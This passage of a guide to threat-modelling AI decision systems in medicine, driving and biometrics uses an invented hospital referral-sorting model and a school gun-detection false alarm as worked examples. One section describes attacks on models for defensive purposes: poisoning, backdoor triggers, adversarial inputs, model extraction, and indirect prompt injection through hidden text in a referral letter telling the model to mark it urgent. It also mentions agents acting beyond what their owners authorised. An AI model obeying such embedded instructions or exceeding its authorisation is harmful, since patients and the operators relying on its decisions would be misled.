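# Threat modelling for AI decision systems: who approves them, and which decisions a person must keep, in medicine, driving and biometrics

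## What it means to threat-model a decision made by a model

On 20 October 2025, software that monitors the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a possible gun on Taki Allen, a 17-year-old sitting outside after football practice. School safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal missed the cancellation and, The Baltimore Banner reported, passed the alert on. Police came, drew their guns and handcuffed Allen while they searched him. Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) reports that they found only a crumpled bag of crisps.

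Threat modelling means working out beforehand, in writing, how a system could go wrong and what to do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it more narrowly as analysing representations of a system (often diagrams) to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. This section needs wider definitions because what happened to Allen was neither a break-in nor a leak. A decision system is the model together with the data, software, people and rules that turn its output into a decision. A threat is any way the decision system could cause harm, whether someone attacks it or it fails on its own. A threat model is a written account of what the system is, what can go wrong with it, what the organisation will do about that, and how it checked. Controls are measures that make a threat less likely, less harmful or quicker to detect. Residual risk is the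 risk that remains once controls are in place, and somebody has to accept or refuse it.

At Kenwood, the decision system included the camera software, three reviewers, the messages that carried alerts and cancellations, a principal and a police precinct. The software made the first mistake, and the reviewers caught it. The later failures involved the people and the messages between them. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the district intended the notices to other administrators for awareness only, but one notice was enough to bring the police.

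### The four questions

Most current work on threat modelling starts from four questions that Adam Shostack, who ran the practice at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words them as follows:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Suppose a hospital (an invented one) wants to buy a model that reads referral letters from family doctors and sorts them into urgent and routine. To say what it is working on, the hospital draws the route that a letter takes from the doctor's surgery to a booked appointment, including the clerk who scans it and the nurse who works through the list. Among the things that can go wrong, the model may file a letter describing a likely cancer under routine. As for what to do about it, Shostack lists the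 standard choices of risk management: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer. The hospital could have a nurse read every letter marked routine, or drop the automatic sorting, or accept some misfiled letters in writing, or make the supplier liable for them. (Liability moves the cost. It does nothing for the patient who waited.)

Shostack first meant "Did we do a good job?" as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. The question later grew to cover whether anyone had fixed the problems, and then whether the work had been worth the effort. The Manifesto's wording is "a good enough job", which suits beginners, though Shostack thinks it distracts from the long run.

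Shostack chose the plain wording deliberately. People argue about what counts as a threat, so he asked "What can go wrong?", which both booking clerks and engineers can answer. He also didn't ask how to fix the problem, because sometimes the right response is to redesign the feature or live with the risk.

Threat modelling developed in software security. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, told Microsoft's product teams to use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, to identify threats while a product was still being designed. Their memo ran in an internal journal and was not made public for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Microsoft made threat modelling a core part of its effort to deal with the security problems in its products (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology*,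 2025). Some versions of the method had nine or eleven steps, which was a lot for engineers with perhaps two hours of recent training. The four questions come from a version with four steps, which Shostack (2008) described in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*: draw a diagram, enumerate the threats, mitigate them, and validate the result.

Shostack's evidence for the method came from experience. The method had found flaws in Microsoft's designs, and engineers without much security knowledge could use it. When an anonymous reviewer asked for evidence that the approach was the right one, Shostack replied that he claimed only that it was useful. His experience was with commercial software and with analysts who could read the code or talk to the people who wrote it.

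In *Who Are “We”?*, Shostack later conceded that his threat-modelling questions had assumed "we" were a team analysing its own product. He proposed four other questions for people who had no part in building the system: What have they delivered? How will it hurt us? Can we protect ourselves? Should we even use it? A hospital that buys a model needs both sets, because it did not build the model but does build the workflow around it. Its patients have little say in whether to use the model, because the hospital has already decided for them.

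### What a learned model changes

Microsoft's method was developed for software that people wrote line by line. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, through a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so no engineer can open the hospital's model and find the line that makes a cough with weight loss urgent. After the Kenwood alert, a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the crisp bag, while Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

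The hospital can at least ask about the data. *Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Spring, Fallon and colleagues, 2019), a Carnegie Mellon guide for managers choosing such tools, lists three ways data can fall short: examples are missing or poor, there are too few to cover each context, or they do not represent the place where the tool will run. Letters from another city's hospitals could have all three problems. Adam Shostack observed in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) that representative training data can still carry bias. If hospital staff have for years been slow to treat some group's symptoms as urgent, a model trained on an accurate record of their choices will reproduce that pattern.

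A model can also be wrong without raising an error. Ordinary software often stops or shows a message when something breaks, but a model that misreads a letter returns "routine" in the same form as a correct answer. Similarly, when a gun detector misses a gun, the person waiting for alerts sees no alert, just as they would if the corridor were empty. Omnilert, the product that flagged Allen, was also in use at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed a girl there. It did not detect his gun, according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025).

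A model can also repeat the same error across many cases. Different nurses misfile different letters, but if one model reads them all and misreads the template that a particular surgery uses, the error will affect every patient of that surgery until somebody notices. Baltimore County similarly relies on one detection program for 9,500 cameras. In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft warns that a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment, so "unlikely" is a poor reason to set a severe harm aside. A single hospital handles far fewer interactions than that, but its supplier may not.

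Finally, the output becomes a decision about a person. The model produces a score, but the patient gets an appointment date, and in Allen's case a police car arrived. The Salon article argues that uncertainty gets lost in this step, because once a system has signalled a threat, people stop asking how certain the signal is and start asking what to do. Kenwood only partly fits this argument, since the reviewers did question the signal and got the answer right. The principal was enlarging the image on a phone, and the Inspector General found that this could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text.

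### Attack and accident in one document

Security deals with harm that someone causes on purpose, and safety with harm that nobody intends. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes this distinction and notes that the two fields rely on different methods. A hospital has a security problem if a family doctor discovers that certain phrases move a letter up the queue and pastes them into every referral. It has a safety problem if a letter is scanned so faintly that the model misses half the symptoms.

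Safety and security specialists can judge the same flaw differently. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model past its restrictions. Safety specialists look at how much harm follows, while security specialists consider a restriction to have failed if an attacker can break it, whatever the attacker does next.

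Specialists have reasons to work separately, and some guides to threat modelling cover only attacks. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, defines threat modelling as evaluating an enterprise's systems with the mindset of a hacker. That exercise would probably have missed the Kenwood case, which didn't involve a hacker.

A decision system needs one document that covers both attacks and accidental failures, mainly because the harm is the same either way. A patient with cancer who is wrongly put in the routine pile is no better off if it happened by accident. Controls against one can also affect the other. Letting any member of hospital staff override the model quickly is sensible protection against its errors, but it also gives staff an easy way to move a friend up the list. And whoever accepts the residual risk has to see all of it. Kohnfelder and Garg's original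 Microsoft memo already covered both, defining a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. Microsoft's later catalogue of machine-learning failures put 11 attacks and 6 unintended failures into a single framework. Shostack liked the attempt but pointed out that the attacks on the list would worry quite different people, though one document can have several owners.

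### Parties, levels and loops

The remaining terms describe who is involved, how much is at stake and what the person in the process actually does.

| Term | Meaning | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The party that builds or sells the system | The company that trained the letter-sorting model |
| Deployer | The party that uses the system on people | The hospital |
| Impact level | A grade for how much harm a wrong decision could do and how hard it would be to undo | High for a cancer letter marked routine, low for a routine letter marked urgent when there are slots to spare |
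| Governance level | A tier of authority in or above an organisation (team, risk function, committee, executive or board, regulator) that may approve a system | The booking team may approve a new letter template, but not the model |
| Human in the loop | A person must approve each decision before it takes effect | A nurse confirms every mark before anyone books an appointment |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in | The model books appointments, and a nurse watches the list and can change it |

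The split between provider and deployer matters because each knows things the other does not. The provider knows what went into the training data, while the deployer knows about local equipment faults, such as a scanner that cuts off the bottom of the page.

The worse and less reversible a harm would be, the higher the level of governance that should decide whether to accept it. ISACA makes executives responsible for setting how much risk the enterprise will bear and for approving the priorities that technical staff recommend.

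A person is in the loop only if every path from the model's output to the consequence runs through that person. On paper, Kenwood had a human in the loop, since safety staff were supposed to validate an alert before anyone called the police. But fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and the principal's call bypassed the reviewers. Even when every path does run through a reviewer, that person may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

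### Why the work comes before the contract

Shostack writes that teams that discover risks late have fewer choices and more arguments, and he compares threat modelling to measuring twice before cutting. For a deployer, the time to do this is before signing the contract. A hospital can then ask for results from testing the model on the hospital's own letters, notice whenever the provider changes the model, and access to the logs. It can ask for the same things after signing, but the provider no longer has a sale to lose. Spring and colleagues end their list of questions for managers with what alternatives the buyer has considered, which is also easiest to answer before signing.

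Baltimore County's three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert ends in 2027. After the Kenwood incident, the district retrained administrators and its police partners and reminded staff of the procedure. The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the vendor's app instead of text messages, and training twice a year. The district could have taken all these sensible measures in 2023 if it had drawn a diagram of who receives what. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have spotted the gap. By October 2025, staff had to unlearn habits formed over two years and thousands of alerts, fewer than 1% of which called for police. The Baltimore Banner reported that investigators could not confirm that the original in-person training had happened, because nobody supplied attendance logs.

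A British case shows more clearly what can happen when threat modelling starts late, although it involved no learned model. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, switched its border checks to a platform called Helios. Users could not correct records themselves, and the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report errors. In the first ten days, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer act on them. A temporary reporting route opened more than a year after launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to raise over 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Those errors could have led to extra border checks for the people affected. Someone who asked "What can go wrong?" before launch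 would have had a fair chance of spotting that records could be wrong.

Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, not as the design documents describe it, but no such system exists before launch. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends early and frequent analysis, which means producing a first version while the design or the contract is still open, then revising it as people start to use the system. This rules out the review that a security adviser leads just before a project goes live, a habit that Shostack feared Microsoft's machine-learning guidance would encourage.

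### The tasks and what each produces

The work falls into five tasks, and each leaves a document that the next one needs.

1. Describe the decision, the system and the people it affects. The product is a diagram that marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties or components with different rights or reliability. The hospital has one where letters arrive from outside and another where the provider's model returns its mark.
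2. Find what can go wrong, with and without an attacker. This yields a threat list.
3. Rate the threats and decide what the organisation must fix before adoption. The list becomes a rated register, with an impact level, a control and an owner for each entry.
4. Settle who may approve the system. The approval record names the person or body, at the right governance level, that accepted or refused the residual risk.
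5. Decide which decisions a person must keep. The oversight rule states where a human is in the loop, where on it, and where the system uses deferral, passing some cases to a person and deciding the rest itself.

The last two tasks overlap. If a committee approves the letter-sorting model on the understanding that a nurse reads every letter marked routine, it has not approved a system in which she reads only a sample. The committee therefore has to see the draft oversight rule before it signs, and if the hospital later relaxes the rule, the approval no longer covers the system in use.

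## Describing the decision, the system and the people it affects

The invented hospital receives 20,000 referral letters a year from family doctors, about 80 every working day. It plans to buy a model that marks each letter urgent, routine or no appointment. Patients whose letters are marked "no appointment" go back to their family doctor with written advice. The model runs on its provider's servers. The product and all the figures are also fictional.

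### The decision in one sentence

Before anyone draws a diagram, somebody should write down the decision in a sentence that names who decides what about whom, on what input and with what effect. The hospital's project plan has only "improve referral management with AI". Spring and colleagues reject "improve our security posture" as a goal because it is too broad to guide the choice of a tool. They want a specification to list the actions a tool can take, what each one does, what it costs and how to test for success. The hospital's second attempt is better:

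> When a family doctor refers a patient, a referral nurse uses the doctor's letter and the model's mark to decide whether the patient gets an urgent appointment, a routine one or none. The booking office acts on her decision the same day.

This wording shows that the input is only the letter and the mark, so a worrying blood test already in the hospital's records affects the decision only if the nurse looks for it. The sentence also makes the nurse answerable for individual letters but leaves open who is answerable for using the model at all. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a template in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, has a field for this person, the "senior responsible owner", who should ideally be accountable for the tool's daily use as well as its technical delivery.

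The next entry describes the current process, which the model has to beat. At present two nurses read every letter, usually within three working days, and ask a consultant about the doubtful ones. They misfile some letters too, but nobody has counted how many. The hospital should ask consultants to re-read a sample of last year's letters before it looks at any error rate for the model. It should also record the problems that staff fix informally. For example, a nurse who sees that page two is missing rings the surgery, whereas the model will probably mark page one alone. The entry should also list other ways to improve the process. A referral form with tick boxes for warning symptoms might provide much of the model's benefit for very little money.

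The next step is to describe the output's role in the decision. Canadian federal departments must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, for their automated decision systems. They are better prepared for it if they already know whether the system will "inform, contribute to or make" the decision, and whether it assists or replaces a person's judgement. A slightly different split works well for the hospital. An output informs when the person weighs it with other evidence, recommends when it names a choice that the person can accept or change, and decides when it takes effect unless somebody stops it. The output of the hospital's model, on paper, is a recommendation.

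Speed, reversibility and the chance to object differ from one mark to the next, so each mark gets its own row.

| Mark | How fast it takes effect | Can anyone undo it? | Who can contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Same day, in the next urgent slot | Yes, though another patient may have lost the slot | The consultant who sees the patient |
| Routine | Same day, but any harm builds up over weeks of waiting | Yes, if somebody notices, but the patient does not get the weeks back | The family doctor, or a patient who gets worse and rings |
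| No appointment | When the advice reaches the family doctor | The doctor can refer again | The family doctor, and the patient if anyone tells them |

The last row is the most worrying because a patient whom the hospital turns away is not on any list, and may not know that a model was involved in the decision. Someone will eventually see a patient marked as routine.

### Drawing the diagram

A data flow diagram shows where data comes from, what changes it, where it rests and who receives it. MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which the US Food and Drug Administration paid for, uses a notation with five symbols:

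- A sharp-cornered rectangle is an external entity, meaning anything outside your control. Another division of the same organisation can count.
- A rounded rectangle is a process, meaning running code.
- A drum is a data store, such as a file or a database.
- An arrow is a data flow.
- A closed shape with a dashed outline is a trust boundary.

In a decision system, the second symbol also covers people. The nurse takes in a letter and a mark and produces a decision, so she gets her own rounded rectangle even though she isn't software. Lecture notes from Edinburgh Napier University add two rules that catch omissions: every flow goes to or from a process, and every process has at least one input and one output. If the drawing shows letters passing straight from the scanner's folder into a database, the program that moves them is missing.

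The first diagram of the system can be rough. MITRE and MDIC's worked example is a fictional ankle monitor that predicts strokes, and their first diagram shows only the monitor, a phone app and a cloud service. The second version adds the doctor's computer and the app store, which the device depends on but the product team doesn't control.

The hospital's diagram starts with the family doctor, an external entity, who sends a letter. A clerk scans it, and software converts the image to text, which goes into the referral store. A small program sends the text to the provider's model, which returns a mark. The nurse sees the letter and the mark on a screen, and confirms or changes the mark. The booking software then writes to the appointment list and produces a letter to the patient and the doctor. A log records the mark, the nurse's decision and the time of each.

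Four more parts are easy to leave out.

The training data comes first. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), written for Microsoft's own security reviews, includes the stores of training data and the machines that host them in the scope of the threat model. For the hospital, this means a data store on the provider's side that holds other hospitals' letters and any marks their staff gave them. The hospital should also find out whether data flows the other way, with its own patients' letters going into the next round of training.

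Another arrow carries updates from the provider to the model in use. MITRE and MDIC include software updates among the flows that deserve their own detailed diagram. The chapter *AI Threats*, from No Starch Press, describes how an attacker who has broken into a supplier can reach a customer's systems through an automatic update, because those systems trust that channel. A legitimate update can also do damage, since the new version may read this hospital's letters less well than the old one did. A digital signature shows who sent the update but doesn't reveal this problem.

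The reviewer's screen needs a box because it determines what the nurse can know. She may see the whole letter or a summary, and the mark may appear before she reads anything. An early version of the UK government's template, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, had separate fields for the information a tool gives the decision maker and for the decisions people make.

The last item is the fallback for when the system is down. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has teams ask what happens if a component they rely on becomes unavailable. Here, nurses go back to reading the letters by hand, which works only if the hospital still rosters nurses with the time and practice to read 80 a day. Someone should also check what the booking software does with a letter that has no mark. If it files the letter as routine, an outage will look like a day with few urgent letters.

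### The boundaries and what each one assumes

MITRE and MDIC treat trust boundaries as assumptions about how parties interact, and *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) counts even a signed update as a crossing, because the security assumptions differ between sender and receiver. It therefore makes sense to write the assumption beside each boundary. The hospital has seven:

1. **Surgery to hospital.** Letters come in. The hospital assumes that the doctor wrote down the symptoms that matter.
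2. **Paper to text.** The hospital assumes that the scanner and the conversion software lose nothing important.
3. **Hospital to provider.** Patients' letters go out and marks come back. The hospital assumes that the provider runs the model it sold and uses the letters for nothing else.
4. **Provider's workshop to the model in use.** New versions arrive. The hospital assumes that each is at least as good on its own letters as the last.
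5. **Model to nurse.** The hospital assumes that she reads the letter before she confirms the mark.
6. **Nurse to booking software.** The hospital assumes that nothing reaches the appointment list without her confirmation.
7. **Hospital to patient.** The hospital assumes that its reply arrives, and that a patient who gets worse knows whom to ring.

The UK government's guidance has an example very similar to the second, which looks like a routine technical step. Software that turns images into text for an archive probably needs no public record. The same software might need one if it reads application forms, because it may misread some people's handwriting and so affect who succeeds.

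The third is the hardest to check from the hospital's side. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models that companies sell as an online service. According to the review, the customer at this boundary hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how much text it processed. The customer is paying for what the review calls "service integrity", which means that every output must stay within a small tolerance of what the contracted model would have returned for the same input, and the bill must match the published price. Among the cryptographic and hardware defences against a provider that the review examined, it found none that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

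Some providers will install the model in an environment that the customer controls or audits, which Zhou and colleagues describe as common in healthcare. This gives the hospital much more say over boundary 3 but doesn't change boundary 4. If the product uses a language model, its input also contains a boundary between the provider's instructions and the family doctor's letter. The model receives both as one sequence of text, and nothing in current models enforces the difference between them.

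MITRE and MDIC suggest moving on to the next step once the diagram covers all core functions, labels the critical flows, includes reasons for its boundaries and is clear enough for a stranger to learn how the system works. To check the diagram against daily practice, the hospital can follow ten real letters from the post room to the appointment list and draw what staff do with them.

### What there is to protect

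An asset is anything of value that the threat model should protect. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) sorts the assets of an AI system into eight types: inputs, outputs, details or explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validation and monitoring, the results of both, and the settings that govern design and training. The list helps a team find places that an attacker could reach, but it does not include people. A team that used it alone might work hard to protect the provider's model parameters and never mention a late cancer diagnosis.

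Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* does put user safety at the head of its list. At the hospital, however, the user is the nurse, and the person at risk never touches the system. The hospital's own list therefore begins with the patients:

- their health, including the time they lose while waiting
- their right to fair treatment, whatever language they speak and whichever surgery they use
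- their privacy
- their ability to find out what happened and object
- the health of other patients, who lose a slot whenever a letter goes to urgent by mistake
- the nurses' skill at reading letters, which the fallback depends on
- the accuracy of the referral store, the appointment list and the log
- the model, the hospital's money and its reputation

Microsoft notes that an explicit list also forces a team to ask what the system should never do. Here, one possible rule is that the model should never turn a patient away unless a nurse has read the letter.

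### Where descriptions go wrong

Many diagrams stop at the model. In *AI Threats*, the diagram of a model that a customer reaches over the internet ends when the response returns to the user's browser. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect the software, but in a decision system most of the harm comes later, as it did at Kenwood. The hospital's diagram has to continue until the patient sees a doctor or learns that there will be no appointment.

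In other diagrams, the provider's side is a single box with a logo in it. The hospital can't guess the details, but it can draw the parts that must exist (training data, test results, update channel, subcontractors) and put a question mark on each. The question marks keep the diagram from looking finished and show what someone still has to find out.

A third error is to write that the model "recommends" when staff nearly always follow its advice without reading the letters. In that case, the description should record that the model decides. Suppose the nurse has 80 letters to get through, and the screen offers a large "confirm" button and a small menu for anything else. After a month she may be changing almost nothing. The log will record how often she disagrees and how long she spends on each letter. A low rate of disagreement proves little by itself, since an accurate model would also leave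 her little to change, but a confirmation four seconds after a three-page letter opens is fairly clear evidence that she did not read it.

The use can also widen after approval. In the second year, a manager may start sorting the urgent pile by the model's confidence score, or give the model letters from dentists, who write differently. Each change seems too small to count as buying a new system. The Government of Canada requires departments to review and update their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The hospital can adopt a similar rule by reopening the threat model whenever its one-sentence description of the decision changes.

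### Questions for the provider

Five of the seven questions in Spring and colleagues' guide are for the supplier. They cover the data, how the tool will address the problem, its protection against attack, its unintended effects and its evaluation. Together with points from Marshall and colleagues and from Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, they give the hospital this list:

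1. Whose letters did you train the model on, from which years, and who decided the correct marks?
2. How did you test it, on which patients, and where do you expect the results not to hold?
3. What does a well-formed letter look like to the model, and what does the model do with one that isn't?
4. If a mark is wrong but raises no error, how would you or we find out?
5. Which other companies' models, data or servers do you depend on?
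6. When does the model change, will you tell us first, and can we go back to the previous version?
7. What do you keep of our letters, and do you train on them?
8. Who can alter the model or its training data, and how would you notice tampering?
9. Which logs do we get if a patient challenges a decision?

A good answer includes evidence. For the second question, Spring and colleagues would expect the data sources, the study design, the measures of success, the target population, an analysis of missing evidence and how far the results should generalise. An accuracy figure alone, such as 95%, covers almost none of this.

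Suppliers sometimes refuse to answer questions, citing intellectual property. The UK government advises going through the questions with them and explaining that the answers need only give a high-level picture. That may be enough for the first question, since the hospital needs to know where the letters came from but does not need to read them.

If the provider doesn't answer, the threat model still has to include the gap. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have teams state and justify their security assumptions about components they can't inspect, even completely closed ones. These assumptions should be unfavourable, so if the provider won't say whether it tested the model on letters about children, the hospital should assume that it didn't. The Government of Canada, by contrast, tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option on its questionnaire when they don't know an answer. That is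 cautious for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer. A hospital that borrowed the questionnaire would do better to choose the highest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a risk question.

The hospital can close some gaps itself. It can keep 200 old letters whose correct marks its consultants have agreed on, and run them through the model every month. A few marks may vary by chance, since some models give different outputs for the same input, but a larger shift suggests the provider has changed something. The hospital can also keep its own log.

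For each gap that remains, the hospital should ask what would happen to patients if the unfavourable assumption were true. If nobody had tested the model on children's letters, nurses could read those letters without it. If the provider changed the model without notice and refused to stop, the monthly check might miss a change for four weeks, during which about 1,600 letters would pass through the system. If the hospital can neither check an assumption nor protect patients if it is wrong, it should exclude any use that depends on it from the purchase, or not buy the model.

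## Finding what can go wrong, with and without an attacker

The hospital's diagram has seven boundaries, and the hospital's next task is to ask what can go wrong at every box and arrow. Most teams use prompts for this, because a group without prompts will probably list whatever went wrong last year. STRIDE, the list Microsoft's product teams received in 1999, has one prompt for each letter of its name. Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* matches each kind of threat to the security property it breaks.

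| Threat | What happens | Property it breaks | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody poses as another person or system | Authenticity | *Family doctor:* a patient's relative sends a letter under the doctor's name |
| Tampering | Somebody changes data or code without permission | Integrity | *Referral store:* somebody edits a letter after the clerk has scanned it |
| Repudiation | Somebody denies an action, and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | *Log:* two nurses share a login, so either can deny confirming a bad mark |
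| Information disclosure | Somebody sees data they have no right to see | Confidentiality | *Flow to the provider:* an eavesdropper copies letters on their way to the model |
| Denial of service | Somebody uses up or blocks a resource that others need | Availability | *Provider's model:* a flood of requests stops it from returning marks all morning |
| Elevation of privilege | Somebody gains rights they should not have | Authorisation | *Booking software:* a clerk acquires a nurse's rights and moves a friend up the list |

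Not every prompt applies to every part of a diagram. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) examines a healthcare system element by element, using Shostack's rules for which prompts apply to each symbol. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow, those three and repudiation apply to a data store, and all six prompts apply to a process.

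The choice of symbol therefore affects what a team finds. Jaal and Bahsi noticed that some earlier studies had drawn the model as an external entity, which rules out tampering and disclosure before anyone has considered them. The hospital could easily make this mistake, since the model runs on the provider's servers. It should draw the model as a process inside the provider's boundary and ask all six questions.

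Mauri and Damiani also adapt the properties to learned models. They count a model as available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, so a model that promptly returns worthless marks is not available.

### Attacks on the learned part

A team can answer all six STRIDE prompts without thinking of an attack on the model itself. Adam Shostack wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that he would not generally expect analysts using STRIDE to find attacks that rely on subtly altered inputs unless they had special training. Most teams will also need a catalogue of attacks on models.

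The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which sort or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. Sorting letters is a predictive job, but if the provider built the product on a language model, the hospital needs both parts of the taxonomy.

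An attacker who can change the training data can change what the model does later. Marshall and colleagues distinguish targeted poisoning, which makes a model get particular cases wrong, from indiscriminate poisoning, which ruins the quality of the whole dataset. Labels can be easier to corrupt than the data they describe. At the energy company that Mauri and Damiani studied, devices at the power stations signed each reading, which ruled out false readings from outside. The signatures could not stop anyone from switching the labels, because the company added those afterwards. The hospital has the same gap if the provider retrains the model on nurses' decisions, because some of the marks could be false even if every letter is genuine.

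Other attackers leave the model alone and change what it reads. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, state the attacker's task mathematically. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *y* the correct output. The attacker wants an altered input *A(x)* that satisfies two conditions:

- ‖*A(x)* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, so the altered input stays within a small distance ε of the original
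- *f(A(x))* ≠ *y*, so the model gets it wrong

The change to an image may be too faint for a person to notice, but it can also be in plain view, as with altered road signs. The distance between the original and the altered version is harder to define for a letter, but swapping a few words for synonyms could have the same effect. Marshall and colleagues also mention attacks with more modest aims, which merely lower the model's confidence or use floods of false alarms to overwhelm the people who monitor it.

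If the product uses a language model, an attacker can manipulate it by writing an instruction. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection when the instruction is in material the model processes, such as a web page or a letter. An attacker might add a line of small grey type at the foot of a referral, instructing the model to mark it urgent. White type on white paper would be lost when the hospital scanned the letter, but it would remain in a letter sent as a file. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, because an instruction can make a model stop working, answer wrongly or reveal information.

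Someone who sends a model enough queries and records the answers may be able to train a copy of it. The answers can also reveal some of the training data, or whether a particular person's record was part of it. According to Marshall and colleagues, researchers predicted a patient's main procedure, such as an operation, from attributes like age, gender and hospital. Mauri and Damiani's demanding definition of confidentiality compares a model trained on a set of records with the same model retrained after one record is replaced with a random one. Anyone who observes both models should learn no more about the original record from the first than from the second.

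An attacker with access to the supplier's systems could also plant a backdoor in the model. The model would then behave normally until an input contained a trigger the attacker had chosen. The hospital's monthly run of 200 old letters would not detect the backdoor unless one of the letters contained the trigger. Jaal and Bahsi list a cruder attack, in which someone gets into the store of finished models and replaces one with a malicious model.

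ATLAS, a knowledge base from the US research organisation MITRE, describes how attackers carry out such attacks. It lists attackers' goals at each stage (tactics) and the ways of reaching them (techniques), along with countermeasures and case studies. The September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). That release also began to grade the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, which doesn't show that a criminal has used it. Vectra AI, a security vendor, counts 84 techniques by November 2025 in *MITRE ATLAS explained* and reports another update in February 2026, so a threat model that draws on ATLAS should record the version. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends the shared vocabulary in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) because teams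 without one often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Teams that use ATLAS could treat its list of techniques the same way.

Using an AI agent, a model that operates other software by itself, adds the threat that the agent can act beyond what its owner authorised. MITRE (2026) documented attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight.

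### Failures that need no attacker

Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker, because the research they classify does not cover such flaws. These failures will probably harm the hospital's patients more than attacks will, since they can happen on any working day without anyone intending harm.

The letters can change after training ends. If the hospital takes over the patients of a clinic in a retirement town, the mix of illnesses shifts, and "more tired than usual" may no longer point to the same illnesses. This is called drift. The format can change too. A surgery might install software that prints warning symptoms in a shaded box, which the scanner turns solid black, so the converted text loses its most important lines. Jaal and Bahsi's diagram includes a process that regularly checks the accuracy of the model in use, because drift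 and faulty software updates can both lower it.

A model can also be good at predicting the wrong thing. The target variable is the quantity a model is trained to predict. The hospital wants to know who needs to be seen soon, but nobody records need directly, so the provider has to substitute a quantity that was recorded. Suppose it chose the number of days that past patients waited. Waiting times depend on how ill people were, but also on who rang to complain and which clinics had free slots. The model would learn all of this, and it would look excellent when tested against past waiting times. Mauri and Damiani describe a general form of this failure, in which people write the requirements without considering the circumstances that made the model necessary.

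An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Microsoft warns that models perform differently across languages, dialects and cultural contexts, which matters even without an attacker. Suppose 2,000 of the year's letters deserve an urgent mark and the model misses 100 of them, or 5%. If 200 of the 2,000 concern patients who spoke to their doctor through an interpreter, and the model misses 40 of those, it misses 20% of their urgent letters and about 3% of everyone else's. A supplier could truthfully quote 5%, although neither group has that error rate.

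People also use systems in conditions that nobody designed for. Microsoft's examples include a user who wrongly assumes that a safeguard exists. A nurse might believe that the model checks each letter against the patient's record, when it receives only the letter. A manager might rank family doctors' surgeries by how many of their letters the model marks "no appointment". Nobody tested the model for this purpose, and a doctor who writes short letters could rank poorly.

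The model's decisions can also affect the data that people later use to judge it. Patients marked urgent get tests, and the tests find illnesses. Patients turned away get no tests at the hospital, so its records don't show when the model was wrong about them. If the provider retrains the model on those records, it learns its past mistakes as correct answers. An error count from the same records might even fall from year to year. To see the mistakes, the hospital would have to find out what happened to some of the patients it turned away.

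A partial outage is worse than a complete one. When the whole system stops, somebody notices and the nurses go back to reading the pages themselves. If only the text conversion fails, the model receives blank pages and may mark them routine because they contain no symptoms.

### What a hazard method adds

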